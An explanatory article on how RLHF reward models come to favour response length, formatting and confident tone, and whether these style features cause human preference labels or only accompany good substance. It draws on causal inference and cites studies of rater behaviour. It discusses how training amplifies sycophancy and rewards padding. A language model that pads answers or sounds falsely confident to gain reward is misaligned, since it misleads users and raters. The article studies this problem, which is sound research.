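# When Style Predicts Human Preference Labels: Spurious Correlation and Real but Unwanted Influence

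## How preference labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of model responses. It is one stage of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Reward models often come to favour long responses, heavy formatting and a confident tone. Raters may be responding to these features themselves, or the features may just tend to accompany good answers.

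### From a choice to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two responses to a user who asks how to sleep better. The short one is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine at night, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The long one has a title, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a one-line rule, and closing advice about seeing a clinician.

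A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. That person may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows several ways of collecting these labels. Annotators for early Claude models marked their preference on an eight-point scale, some ChatGPT users get two answers side by side, and visitors to Chatbot Arena (a public site, since renamed Arena) vote between the answers of two models. Most developers reduce these labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

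The label doesn't record why the rater chose one response over the other. Our rater may have liked the extra advice or the headings, or may have skimmed both responses and assumed the longer one was written with more care. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because raters work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

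The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, the researchers started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and added a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

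Here r(A) is the score of response A, and sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Say the reward model gives the long answer about sleep 1.4 and the short one 1.0. The gap is 0.4, and sigmoid(0.4) = 1/(1 + 0.67) = 0.60. The model therefore predicts that 60 raters in 100 would choose the long answer.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. The loss for each label is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.51 for a label that favors the long answer and 0.91 for one that favors the short answer. Each label for the long answer widens the gap between the scores, and each label for the short one narrows it. If 100 raters split 60 to 40, these effects balance at a gap of log(60/40), which is about 0.4. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the raters' choices are.

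Adding 5 to both scores would not change any prediction. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show more generally that, under suitable assumptions, the labels determine differences between rewards but not their absolute level, so a score of 1.4 has no meaning on its own. The formula also doesn't imply that human values are a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of the response the rater was using, on the kinds of response the data cover. If raters used length to choose between responses, the score therefore reflects length.

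### From a score to a trained language model

Real datasets rarely contain 100 judgements of one pair. The reward model has to learn from many different pairs which features go with being chosen, and then score responses that no rater has seen. It can easily come to rely on length, because length is easy to compute for every response.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly reward model scores correlate with length. One of their datasets was WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to open-ended questions. People preferred the longer answer only slightly more often, in 55.7% of pairs. But when the researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. Their analysis of the training process suggests why. The model gave the two answers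 in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When it did score one answer higher by a wide margin, it usually favored the longer one, including in pairs where people had preferred the shorter one.

The next stage can enlarge the tilt again. Developers train the language model to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to this problem:

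new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β sets how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. On the sleep question, the gap of 0.4 corresponds to odds of about 1.5 to 1 among raters in favour of the long answer. If the starting model writes the long and short answers equally often, the trained model's odds of writing the long answer are the raters' odds raised to the power β. At β = 1, it writes the long answer 60% of the time, as often as raters chose it. This rises to 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10, even though 40% of raters prefer the short answer.

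These values of β are not extreme, since the standard drift penalty used by Singhal and colleagues is equivalent to β = 25. But the formula describes an ideal end point, which practical algorithms only approximate.

Best-of-N sampling, a simpler way to use a reward model, has the same tendency. The language model writes N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4 and the same starting model, at least one response is long in 15 cases out of 16, so the user gets a long answer 94% of the time. Any positive gap, however small, gives the same result.

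Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any bounded property of a response. Training makes a property more common exactly when the property correlates positively with e^(β × score) among the starting model's own responses. This holds whatever the reason for the correlation. The theorem also implies that training can't make long answers more common if the starting model never writes them.

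On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found that training lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When they compared responses of similar length, only 2% of the total gain in score remained, so nearly all of it came from moving to longer responses. On a dataset of technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% remained, so the dominance of length depends on the data. They also replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model's responses beat those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. The judges were language models standing in for people, and may themselves have preferred longer responses.

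All this work used 7-billion-parameter models in 2023, so the exact sizes are out of date. Developers now also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and some reward models write a critique before giving a score. The basic difficulty remains wherever the training signal comes from people's comparisons, and Lambert still calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

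### Causal graphs

A correlation of 0.72 between length and score means that the two tend to rise and fall together. Asking whether one causes the other requires some vocabulary from causal inference. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) uses vaccination as an example.

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For example, a graph might include a person's underlying health, whether they get a vaccine, and whether they fall ill. An arrow runs from vaccine to illness because the vaccine protects against it. Another runs from health to vaccine because doctors often cannot vaccinate someone with an active condition, and a third runs from health to illness because people in poor health get worse symptoms. Health is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. It would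 make vaccination and illness correlate even if the vaccine did nothing.

In an invented example, 20% of people have a condition, and doctors vaccinate 10% of them and 70% of everyone else. Among people with the condition, 40% fall ill without the vaccine and 30% with it. Among the rest, 10% fall ill without it and 5% with it. Overall, about 6% of the vaccinated and 23% of the unvaccinated fall ill, a difference of 17 percentage points. But 10% of people would fall ill if everyone were vaccinated and 16% if no one were, so the vaccine's own effect is only 6 points. The rest of the difference arises because the vaccinated were healthier to begin with.

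The first comparison uses observed values. The second uses an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and sees what follows. The notation for it is do(...), and the two quantities differ only in how they weight the confounder:

P(ill | vaccine) = sum over health of P(health | vaccine) × P(ill | vaccine, health)

P(ill | do(vaccine)) = sum over health of P(health) × P(ill | vaccine, health)

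When we intervene to set a variable, we erase every arrow that points into it on the graph. For example, if we decide who gets the vaccine, a person's health no longer affects whether they get it.

A third variable can also lie between a cause and its effect. The vaccine raises antibodies, which prevent illness, so antibodies are a mediator, a variable through which the vaccine has its effect. Comparing only people of equal health removes the distortion from a confounder. If we also compared only people with equal antibody levels, we would remove the effect we wanted to measure. We can't tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator from the data alone, so we have to know how the data arose.

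Causal graphs can also describe preference labels. In the graph that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose, arrows run from the prompt and the two responses to the value that the rater privately places on each response, and from those two values to the label. They also describe a confounder, the rater's expertise. When people write their own prompts, a medical expert will tend to ask about niche topics and so receive detailed responses full of jargon, which the expert is also more likely to enjoy. Expertise thus affects both the responses and the choice between them, and a reward model trained on these labels could wrongly predict that everyone likes jargon. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the arrow from expertise to prompt.

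To study length by observation, researchers sort existing pairs by which response is longer and count how often the longer one won. To study it by intervention, they lengthen one response, change nothing else, and ask raters to choose again.

### Style and substance

Style is how a response is presented, including its length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. Substance is what the response says, including whether it is correct, relevant and complete. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, illustrates the difference with two imaginary models, one that writes terse, accurate answers and good code, and another that is less accurate but writes long, flowery, well-formatted text.

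Most real pairs differ in several features at once. The long answer about sleep recommends morning light and tells people with lasting problems to see a clinician, and the short one does neither. Removing those points would make the long answer both shorter and less complete. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use succinctness and completeness as an example of features that are hard to separate, since complete responses usually need elaboration and so are rarely succinct.

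Tone is also hard to separate from content. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis of votes on the same site, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The first result looks like an effect of style, but Arena says the negative responses probably won because of prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for harshness and a polite reply fails the task. Changing how confident a response sounds can also change what it claims. "Morning light helps" is a stronger claim than "morning light may help", and the evidence may support only one of them.

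The border between style and substance is blurred, and where someone draws it affects what they find. The distinction is still usable because many changes fall clearly on one side. For example, turning a paragraph into a bulleted list leaves its advice intact, but replacing a safe dose with a dangerous one changes the substance, even if the two sentences look similar.

LMSYS measured style by four features it could count: length, headers, bold text and lists. It added these to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, alongside a strength for each language model. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, while none of the other three exceeded 0.031. Under the sigmoid, a coefficient of 0.249 means that one extra unit of length, on LMSYS's normalised scale, raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. This estimate accounts for the overall strength of the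 models, but it comes from observational data, so it does not establish that longer responses win because of their length. LMSYS cautions that step-by-step reasoning, for instance, could make a response both longer and better.

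## Two explanations for the same correlation

Length could predict the Chatbot Arena votes for either of two reasons. In the co-occurrence case, style predicts the label only because it tends to accompany substance that raters like. In the influence case, changing the style changes the rater's choice. The two cases can produce identical labels, as an invented example shows.

### Identical labels from different raters

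Suppose half of all responses are complete, meaning they cover everything the user needed. Covering everything usually takes more words, so suppose 80% of complete responses are long, compared with 20% of incomplete ones. Then half of all responses are long, and 80% of long responses are complete, compared with 20% of short ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose raters see one response at a time and either approve it or not.

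In the co-occurrence case, raters approve 80% of complete responses and 30% of incomplete ones, and ignore length. Their approval still differs by length:

approval of long responses = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

approval of short responses = 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

In the influence case, raters ignore completeness and approve 70% of long responses and 40% of short ones. Someone who knows only each response's length and whether the rater approved it will find these same rates in both cases.

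The same is true of preference labels. Suppose a rater compares a random long response with a random short one and picks whichever they approve of, tossing a coin if they approve of both or neither. The long response wins 65% of the time in both cases. A Bradley-Terry reward model that is given only length will learn a reward gap of log(65/35), or about 0.62, between long and short responses, and it will be equally accurate on new labels from either group of raters. More data won't help distinguish the two cases. Cho points out that when a learner leaves out some of the variables in a process, very different processes can produce the same conditional distribution, and fitting that distribution cannot show which process produced it.

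Intervening on length gives different results in the two cases. If a coin toss decides whether each response is long or short, without changing whether it is complete, then half of the long responses and half of the short ones are complete. In the co-occurrence case, raters now approve 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% of each group. In the influence case, they still approve 70% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones. In the notation of causal inference, P(approve | long) is 70% in both cases, but P(approve | do(long)) is 55% in the co-occurrence case and 70% in the influence case.

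### What padding does

Padding is an intervention of this kind. If a language model learns to end every short response with a paragraph that repeats the rest, each response becomes long while its completeness stays the same, and the reward model raises its score by 0.62.

Raters approve 40% of these responses before the padding is added. Adding it leaves approval at 40% in the co-occurrence case but raises it to 70% in the influence case, so in the influence case the reward model predicts the label correctly. Higher approval does not necessarily mean that the extra paragraph helps the user.

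At first, half of the language model's responses are long, and raters approve 55% overall. After padding makes every response long, the pattern in the data predicts 70% approval. Raters do approve 70% in the influence case, but they still approve 55% in the co-occurrence case.

The result also depends on how the responses become longer. Suppose the system picks long responses from those the starting model already writes, without padding them. Of these, 80% are complete, so raters approve 70% of them even in the co-occurrence case. Length is a useful guide here for the same reason it predicted the original labels. It stops being useful when training makes responses longer without making them more complete, for example by repeating a point, which is usually easier than working out what the user still needs to know.

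### Measuring completeness

In this example, a researcher could tell the cases apart without any intervention by recording whether each response is complete.

| Response | Share of all responses | Approval, co-occurrence case | Approval, influence case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, long | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Complete, short | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Incomplete, long | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Incomplete, short | 40% | 30% | 40% |

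Among complete responses, length makes no difference in the co-occurrence case and a 30-point difference in the influence case. The same is true among incomplete responses. This comparison holds the confounder, completeness, fixed, just as comparing equally healthy people separates the effect of a vaccine from the effect of good health.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In the influence case, raters approve 64% of complete responses and 46% of incomplete ones, although they ignore completeness. A researcher who recorded completeness but not length would conclude that these raters valued thorough answers.

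Real preference datasets rarely record whether a response was complete, and controlling for a rough measure of completeness removes only part of the false gap between long and short responses. Suppose an automated grader judges completeness correctly 80% of the time, for long and short responses alike. In the co-occurrence case, where length has no true effect, raters approve 77% of the long responses that the grader marks as complete and 55% of the short ones. The false gap shrinks only from 30 points to 22 because length still predicts completeness among the responses marked complete. Of these, 94% of the long ones are actually complete, but only half of the short ones are.

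Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulates the same problem with continuous quantities. A hidden variable, the user's engagement, raises both the quality of the content and the length of the response, and preference depends on quality alone. The reward model is a linear regression on length, measured exactly, and quality, measured with noise. With the content unchanged, each added unit of length raises the reward by about 0.53, although length has no true effect on preference.

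Fokoué then removes from the data whatever length can predict, which brings the weight on length to about zero. That is correct only because the simulation gives length no effect. The same step would remove a real effect just as thoroughly, so it can't show whether length influenced the labels in a dataset or was only correlated with them.

### Length and formatting in a real dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* compares the style of responses that raters preferred with that of responses they did not prefer. In the general subset, preferred responses were 8.7% longer, averaging 1,803 characters compared with 1,659. They were 10.6% longer for science and engineering, 19.4% longer for code and 3.6% longer in the multilingual subset. Preferred responses also had more formatting. In the general subset, they averaged 3.5 pieces of bold text, compared with 2.3 in the others, and 5.6 list items, compared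 with 4.9. They also had about three times as many headings, although headings were rare in both groups.

The researchers suggest that raters may prefer longer responses because these are "thought to contain more relevant information", and formatted ones because they look more appealing on the annotation platform and have a clearer structure. The explanation for formatting describes the influence case. The explanation for length could fit either case, because "thought" is ambiguous. If long responses do contain more relevant information, and raters read and value it, length only co-occurs with what they like. But raters may instead see a long response and assume it contains more, in which case length itself affects their choice.

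When both responses were correct and followed the prompt, the guidelines asked raters to favour one that was significantly clearer or better formatted. If raters followed this instruction, formatting didn't merely co-occur with the qualities they preferred. The instructions don't fully settle which explanation is right, however. For code, raters also had to check whether a program had enough comments, the notes that explain what each part does. Comments add characters, so some of the 19.4% gap in the code subset could come from raters rewarding comments, as instructed, with no regard for length.

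Raters also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. The researchers searched these justifications for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% and words about verbosity in 31.2% (38.0% for code). But the verbosity list includes both "concise" and "comprehensive", so the count does not show whether raters favoured shorter or longer responses. More fundamentally, stated reasons may not reveal what influenced a choice, since a rater swayed by length might sincerely write that the response was more comprehensive.

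Small differences in the data accompanied large changes in training. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against a reward model built from the general, science and code subsets. On MT Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, Llama's average response grew from 1,828 to 6,920 characters. With a reward model built from the multilingual subset, where the length gap was smallest, the average was 1,830 characters. The subsets also differ in raters, prompts and languages, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the length gap.

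One prompt asked for a folk melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text. The model trained on the English subsets added an introduction to the notation, an explanation of each line, a list of software and composing tips to the melody. The researchers think such material would be most useful to beginners, and suggest that many of their general raters may have been beginners on niche topics like this one. Those raters would see the additions as substance, while a musician who already uses the notation would find them close to padding. Preferred responses in the English subsets averaged roughly 1,800 to 2,300 characters, so the labels provide little evidence of how anyone would judge a response three times as long.

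### Features that rarely come apart

Even when completeness is recorded, separating it from length depends on the 20% of responses that are either complete and short or incomplete and long. If 98% of complete responses were long and 98% of incomplete ones were short, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten complete short responses, too few for reliable estimates. If every complete response were long and every incomplete one short, no sample of any size could separate the two features.

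Statisticians call the relevant requirement positivity: every combination of features must have some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when combinations become rare but do not vanish. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses on several qualities, and chose two of these, truthfulness and instruction-following. They then discarded the original preferences and computed new labels from a rule of their own:

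reward = 1/4 × truthfulness + 3/4 × instruction-following

The researchers wrote the rule, so they knew which response should win each comparison. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. The reward models received only the texts and labels, not the truthfulness and instruction-following scores.

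Each reward model was then tested on two sets of response pairs. The first contained new pairs with the same correlation as the model's training data. The second was out of distribution, meaning that its pairs followed a different pattern from the training data. In each of these pairs, one response was more truthful and the other was better at following instructions.

| Correlation in training | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
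|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar pairs but by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs, to 57.8%. Guessing would score 50%.

The second column suggests why. When one response is better on both features, it wins whatever weights the rule gives them, so only pairs where the features conflict provide information about the weights. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is half of the data when the features are unrelated and about one pair in seven when the correlation is 0.9. When the correlation is high, the reward model has to learn the trade-off from a small part of its data, and a few unusual pairs can distort what it learns.

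Conflicting pairs are harder to judge even when the features are uncorrelated, where accuracy was 64.5%, so the evidence that correlation matters is the drop from that figure. The labels came from a formula rather than from people, and neither feature was length. Still, a correlation of this size is not unusual. Truthfulness and instruction-following correlate at 0.63 across UltraFeedback as a whole, close to the level at which accuracy on conflicting pairs had already dropped to 59.7%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the difficulty as statistical, because a reward model could still learn the right weights with unlimited data.

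Both of their features actually affected the label. A reward model faces the same difficulty when only one feature affects the label and the other merely occurs alongside it, because the model also has to learn a weight of zero from pairs where the two features conflict.

### Mixtures

Real labels probably come from a mixture of the two cases. Some raters read closely and others skim, and the same person may read a medical answer carefully but skim a poem. Suppose a fraction q of the raters in the example judge by length and the rest judge by completeness. Raters approve 70% of long responses and 40% of short ones whatever the value of q. But if the length of each response were set at random, the gap in approval would be 30 × q points, or 15 points if half of the raters judged by length.

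We can't even tell from the observed gap whether length raises or lowers approval. Suppose raters care a great deal about completeness and mildly dislike length. They approve 88% of complete short responses and 82% of complete long ones, and 28% of incomplete short responses and 22% of incomplete long ones. Length lowers the approval rate by six points in both cases. Overall approval is still 70% for long responses and 40% for short ones, as before, because long responses are complete much more often. Padding responses would make these raters less satisfied but raise the learned score.

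Length predicts labels only weakly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate in which a language model applied the principle that longer is better to existing comparisons. This reproduced 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. But a weak overall correlation could still result from strong effects that cancel out, such as a preference for detail on some prompts and for brevity on others.

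The same paper reports results from Bu and colleagues (2025) for two methods of weakening the link between length and reward. One balances response lengths in the training data, and the other gives the reward model a separate output for length. Both made reward models less accurate on human preferences overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. On those prompts, length was therefore predicting something raters wanted, which may have been length itself or content that takes up space. The loss of accuracy is compatible with both, so measuring how much each contributes in any dataset requires changing the length and asking raters again.

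### Where published graphs put length

Researchers have put length in several different places in causal graphs of preference labels. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng et al., 2023) describes length as a confounder, a nuisance feature that affects the reward and correlates with the prompt and response. It suggests that this correlation may arise because length and the other features share a cause, or because the data collection was biased, for instance because annotators tend to favour longer text. A shared cause alone would give the co-occurrence case, and annotators who favour long text would give the influence case. The graph covers both, so it does not predict what raters would do if someone padded a response.

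In Cho's graph, style is a confounder in the strict sense because it is a common cause of the answer and the rating. The style is verbosity, which affects how the answer is written and, separately, how good it seems to the rater. Cho attributes the second effect to a subconscious belief that a better answer would be longer.

However, the arrow that runs directly from style to rating is hard to interpret. Raters see only the text, so a writer's inclination to be verbose can affect them only by making the text longer. The path from style to rating should therefore pass through the answer. If it does, length is a property of the response that sways the rater, as in the influence case. Cho still calls the resulting correlation spurious, on the grounds that style should not be the basis of a rating, but that is a judgement about what raters ought to do and can't be derived from the graph.

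Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a set of features summarises everything about a text that affects a rater's private valuation, and they list style and length among these features. Elsewhere in the same paper, they name length and formatting as spurious features that a reward model may rely on "instead of the true causal factors". Length cannot be both causal and spurious for the same raters and prompts, though it could be causal for some raters and spurious for the rest.

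Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, also place length on the causal path between a language model's identity and the preference for its responses. They call it an "undesirable mediator", although they call it a confounder too. They study AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model, rather than a person, compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The instruction to add detail will have changed the substance of the responses as well as their length.

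To correct for length, they fitted a regression with separate terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. After the correction, the same change of instruction moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. This correction also requires positivity, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length on a model's win rate requires both long and short responses from that model, which AlpacaEval doesn't check for. If a model always writes long responses, the corrected win rate depends on the regression's assumptions about short responses that the model never wrote.

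## Experiments that change the style and watch the rater

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so Dubois and colleagues' length correction can't show how people respond to length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) regresses human votes from the French arena Compar:IA on formatting, length and vocabulary, but such regressions adjust only for features that someone has measured.

The ideal experiment would change only the style of one response in a pair, then randomly show raters either the original pair or the altered one. Most published experiments fall short of this. Some ask people how likely an answer is to be right instead of which answer they prefer. Others instruct a language model to change the style, which can change the substance as well.

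### Longer explanations for the same answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful test of length. In two experiments, 301 participants read questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and others got trivia questions.

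The first experiment used the models' default explanations. In the second, which had 179 participants, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none, which produced nine versions of the answer to each question. Depending on the model, the median long explanation had 64 to 115 words and the median short one had 24 to 34. The versions without an explanation had about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

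The researchers fixed each answer before generating the explanations and balanced the nine versions across participants. Each participant saw a question only once, but others saw the same question and answer with a different explanation. Long explanations therefore accompanied correct answers about as often as short ones did, which removes the main source of spurious correlation.

Participants were still more confident in answers with longer explanations. The Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length affected confidence than if it did not. It was above 100 for short explanations against none. These Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect.

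The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, which is the probability that a participant gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were likely to be right that the explanations did not convey.

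Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations "at a shallow level", using cues such as length to predict accuracy. That is plausible, but longer explanations also contain more reasons. On a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the short version gave one reason for the answer, while the long version described the collision and explained why other options were wrong. A participant could have read the long version carefully and found it convincing without being able to tell whether the physics was right. The added arguments, rather than the length itself, would then have raised their confidence.

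Most participants could not check the arguments themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers on it, although relying on self-ratings is a poor substitute for testing real experts.

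Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2023 study of peer review by Goldberg and colleagues that comes closer to testing pure padding. People in the study judged longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same, so added arguments can't explain the result. But people may treat a review's length as a sign of the reviewer's effort, and this inference makes less sense for a language model, which can produce another paragraph with almost no effort.

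*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with a newer model, GPT-5. Twenty-four professionals judged whether the model had correctly solved each of 15 critical-thinking problems. The researchers had planted errors in the conclusions of seven solutions. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short solutions, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. If people simply trusted longer text more, they should have caught the most errors in the short solutions.

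However, the researchers sorted solutions into length groups after the fact, and different groups contained different problems. There were only seven flawed solutions across the three groups, so one unusually hard problem could produce much of the difference. The solutions were also short, from 42 to 150 words. The study is therefore weak evidence about length itself, though it gives some reason not to assume that each added word increases trust.

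Being confident in an answer is also different from preferring it. Someone may trust a long explanation more and still choose the short one because it is quicker to read. Steyvers and colleagues used questions with definite answers and leave open whether their results extend to longer, open-ended questions. Many prompts in preference datasets are open-ended.

### Confident tone and missed errors

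In the same experiment, participants were more confident when the model claimed to be "sure" than when it claimed to be "somewhat sure", and more confident when it was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure". Each of these comparisons had a Bayes factor above 100 for all three models.

Participants had good reason to treat these words as evidence, since a person who says "I'm not sure" is often less likely to be right. But the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence. In the judgements where the two happened to match, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressed confidence therefore changes what people believe even when it is uninformative, and whether following it helps them depends on how the model came to express it.

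The uncertain explanations also made different claims. The short "not sure" version of the answer about the carts, for example, gave a reason for doubt, that the carts might have different velocities before and after the collision. The measured effect of certainty is therefore partly an effect of substance, except in the versions without any explanation, where almost nothing else changed.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined whether a confident tone also hides mistakes. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For four sets of responses, they added an instruction before the prompt that raters could not see. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", another to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, and the other two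 to use simple or complex language. A fifth set had no added instruction.

This produced 1,500 responses and, including quality checks, 7,200 annotations. One group of raters checked each response for various kinds of error. A second group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers then checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

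| Instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Misstates the request: raters | Misstates the request: researchers | Repeats itself: raters | Repeats itself: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

Raters marked fewer factual errors as the tone became more assertive, while the researchers found more. Without an instruction about tone, raters marked about one response for every five in which the researchers found a factual error. At that rate, they would have marked about 5.2% of the assertive responses and 2.6% of the cautious ones, but they marked 2.2% and 7.1%. The instructions changed the true error rates, as Hosking and colleagues had expected they might, but this can't explain the raters' judgements,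 which moved in the opposite direction.

The 300 checked responses were divided among five kinds of instruction, so each of the researchers' percentages rests on only about 60 responses, and the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three responses. The researchers describe their own annotations as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. Some of the errors that raters marked in cautious responses may also have been false alarms. The table shows how often each group reported an error, but not whether they reported it in the same responses. A cautious tone could therefore make raters more vigilant, more suspicious of correct statements, or both.

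The cautious instruction also made the models refuse more often, in 24% of cases compared with 3.5%, and the table excludes refusals. If models refused the harder prompts, the remaining cautious responses would contain fewer errors for that reason alone. Hosking and colleagues suggest another cause, that cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. They report that including the refusals did not significantly change their conclusions.

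Complex language had no comparable effect on judgements of fact. Raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. Raters missed most of the errors in both, at a similar rate. The researchers had expected sophisticated language to make a text seem more knowledgeable and hence more accurate, so this result counts against the idea that any impressive style makes a text seem more accurate.

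All of these models except GPT-5 are years out of date, and current ones probably make fewer errors on such tasks. The experiments measured how people react to text, so the result doesn't depend on the text coming from an old model. But people's reactions may have changed since then. Someone who has seen many confident mistakes from chatbots may give less weight to a confident tone than a crowdworker did in 2023.

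### From judgements to choices

A rater who notices fewer errors in an assertive response will not necessarily prefer it. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the raters who scored overall quality gave cautious responses the lowest scores. They scored assertive and complex responses slightly higher than responses generated without a style instruction. Across all responses, the correlation between assertiveness and quality scores was 0.68.

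The causation could run in either direction, since raters may describe a good response as assertive because it is good. The instructions give better evidence because they came before the ratings, but they also changed how useful the responses were. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. With the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. A rater who preferred the second response would be rewarding it for answering the question.

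Missed errors may also have only a limited effect on overall scores. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller effects. This suggests that hiding a factual error would raise the score only a little. But the raters who gave the scores may have already overlooked many of the errors, so the small effect of factual errors could reflect how often raters missed them more than how little they cared about them.

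For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors fared better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Grammar is mostly a matter of presentation, so the raters penalized a flaw in style more than a flaw in substance. The penalty for short answers is harder to interpret, because they usually leave something out.

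*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the ideal experiment. The researchers compared judges' choices between two answers to a question with choices made after one of the answers had been altered. Adding formatting and emoji without changing the substance made human judges more likely to choose that answer. This is direct evidence that style can influence the kind of choice a preference label records. Another alteration added fake references, which change more than style because they falsely imply that a source supports the answer. A judge who gives them weight is therefore responding partly to what the answer claims.

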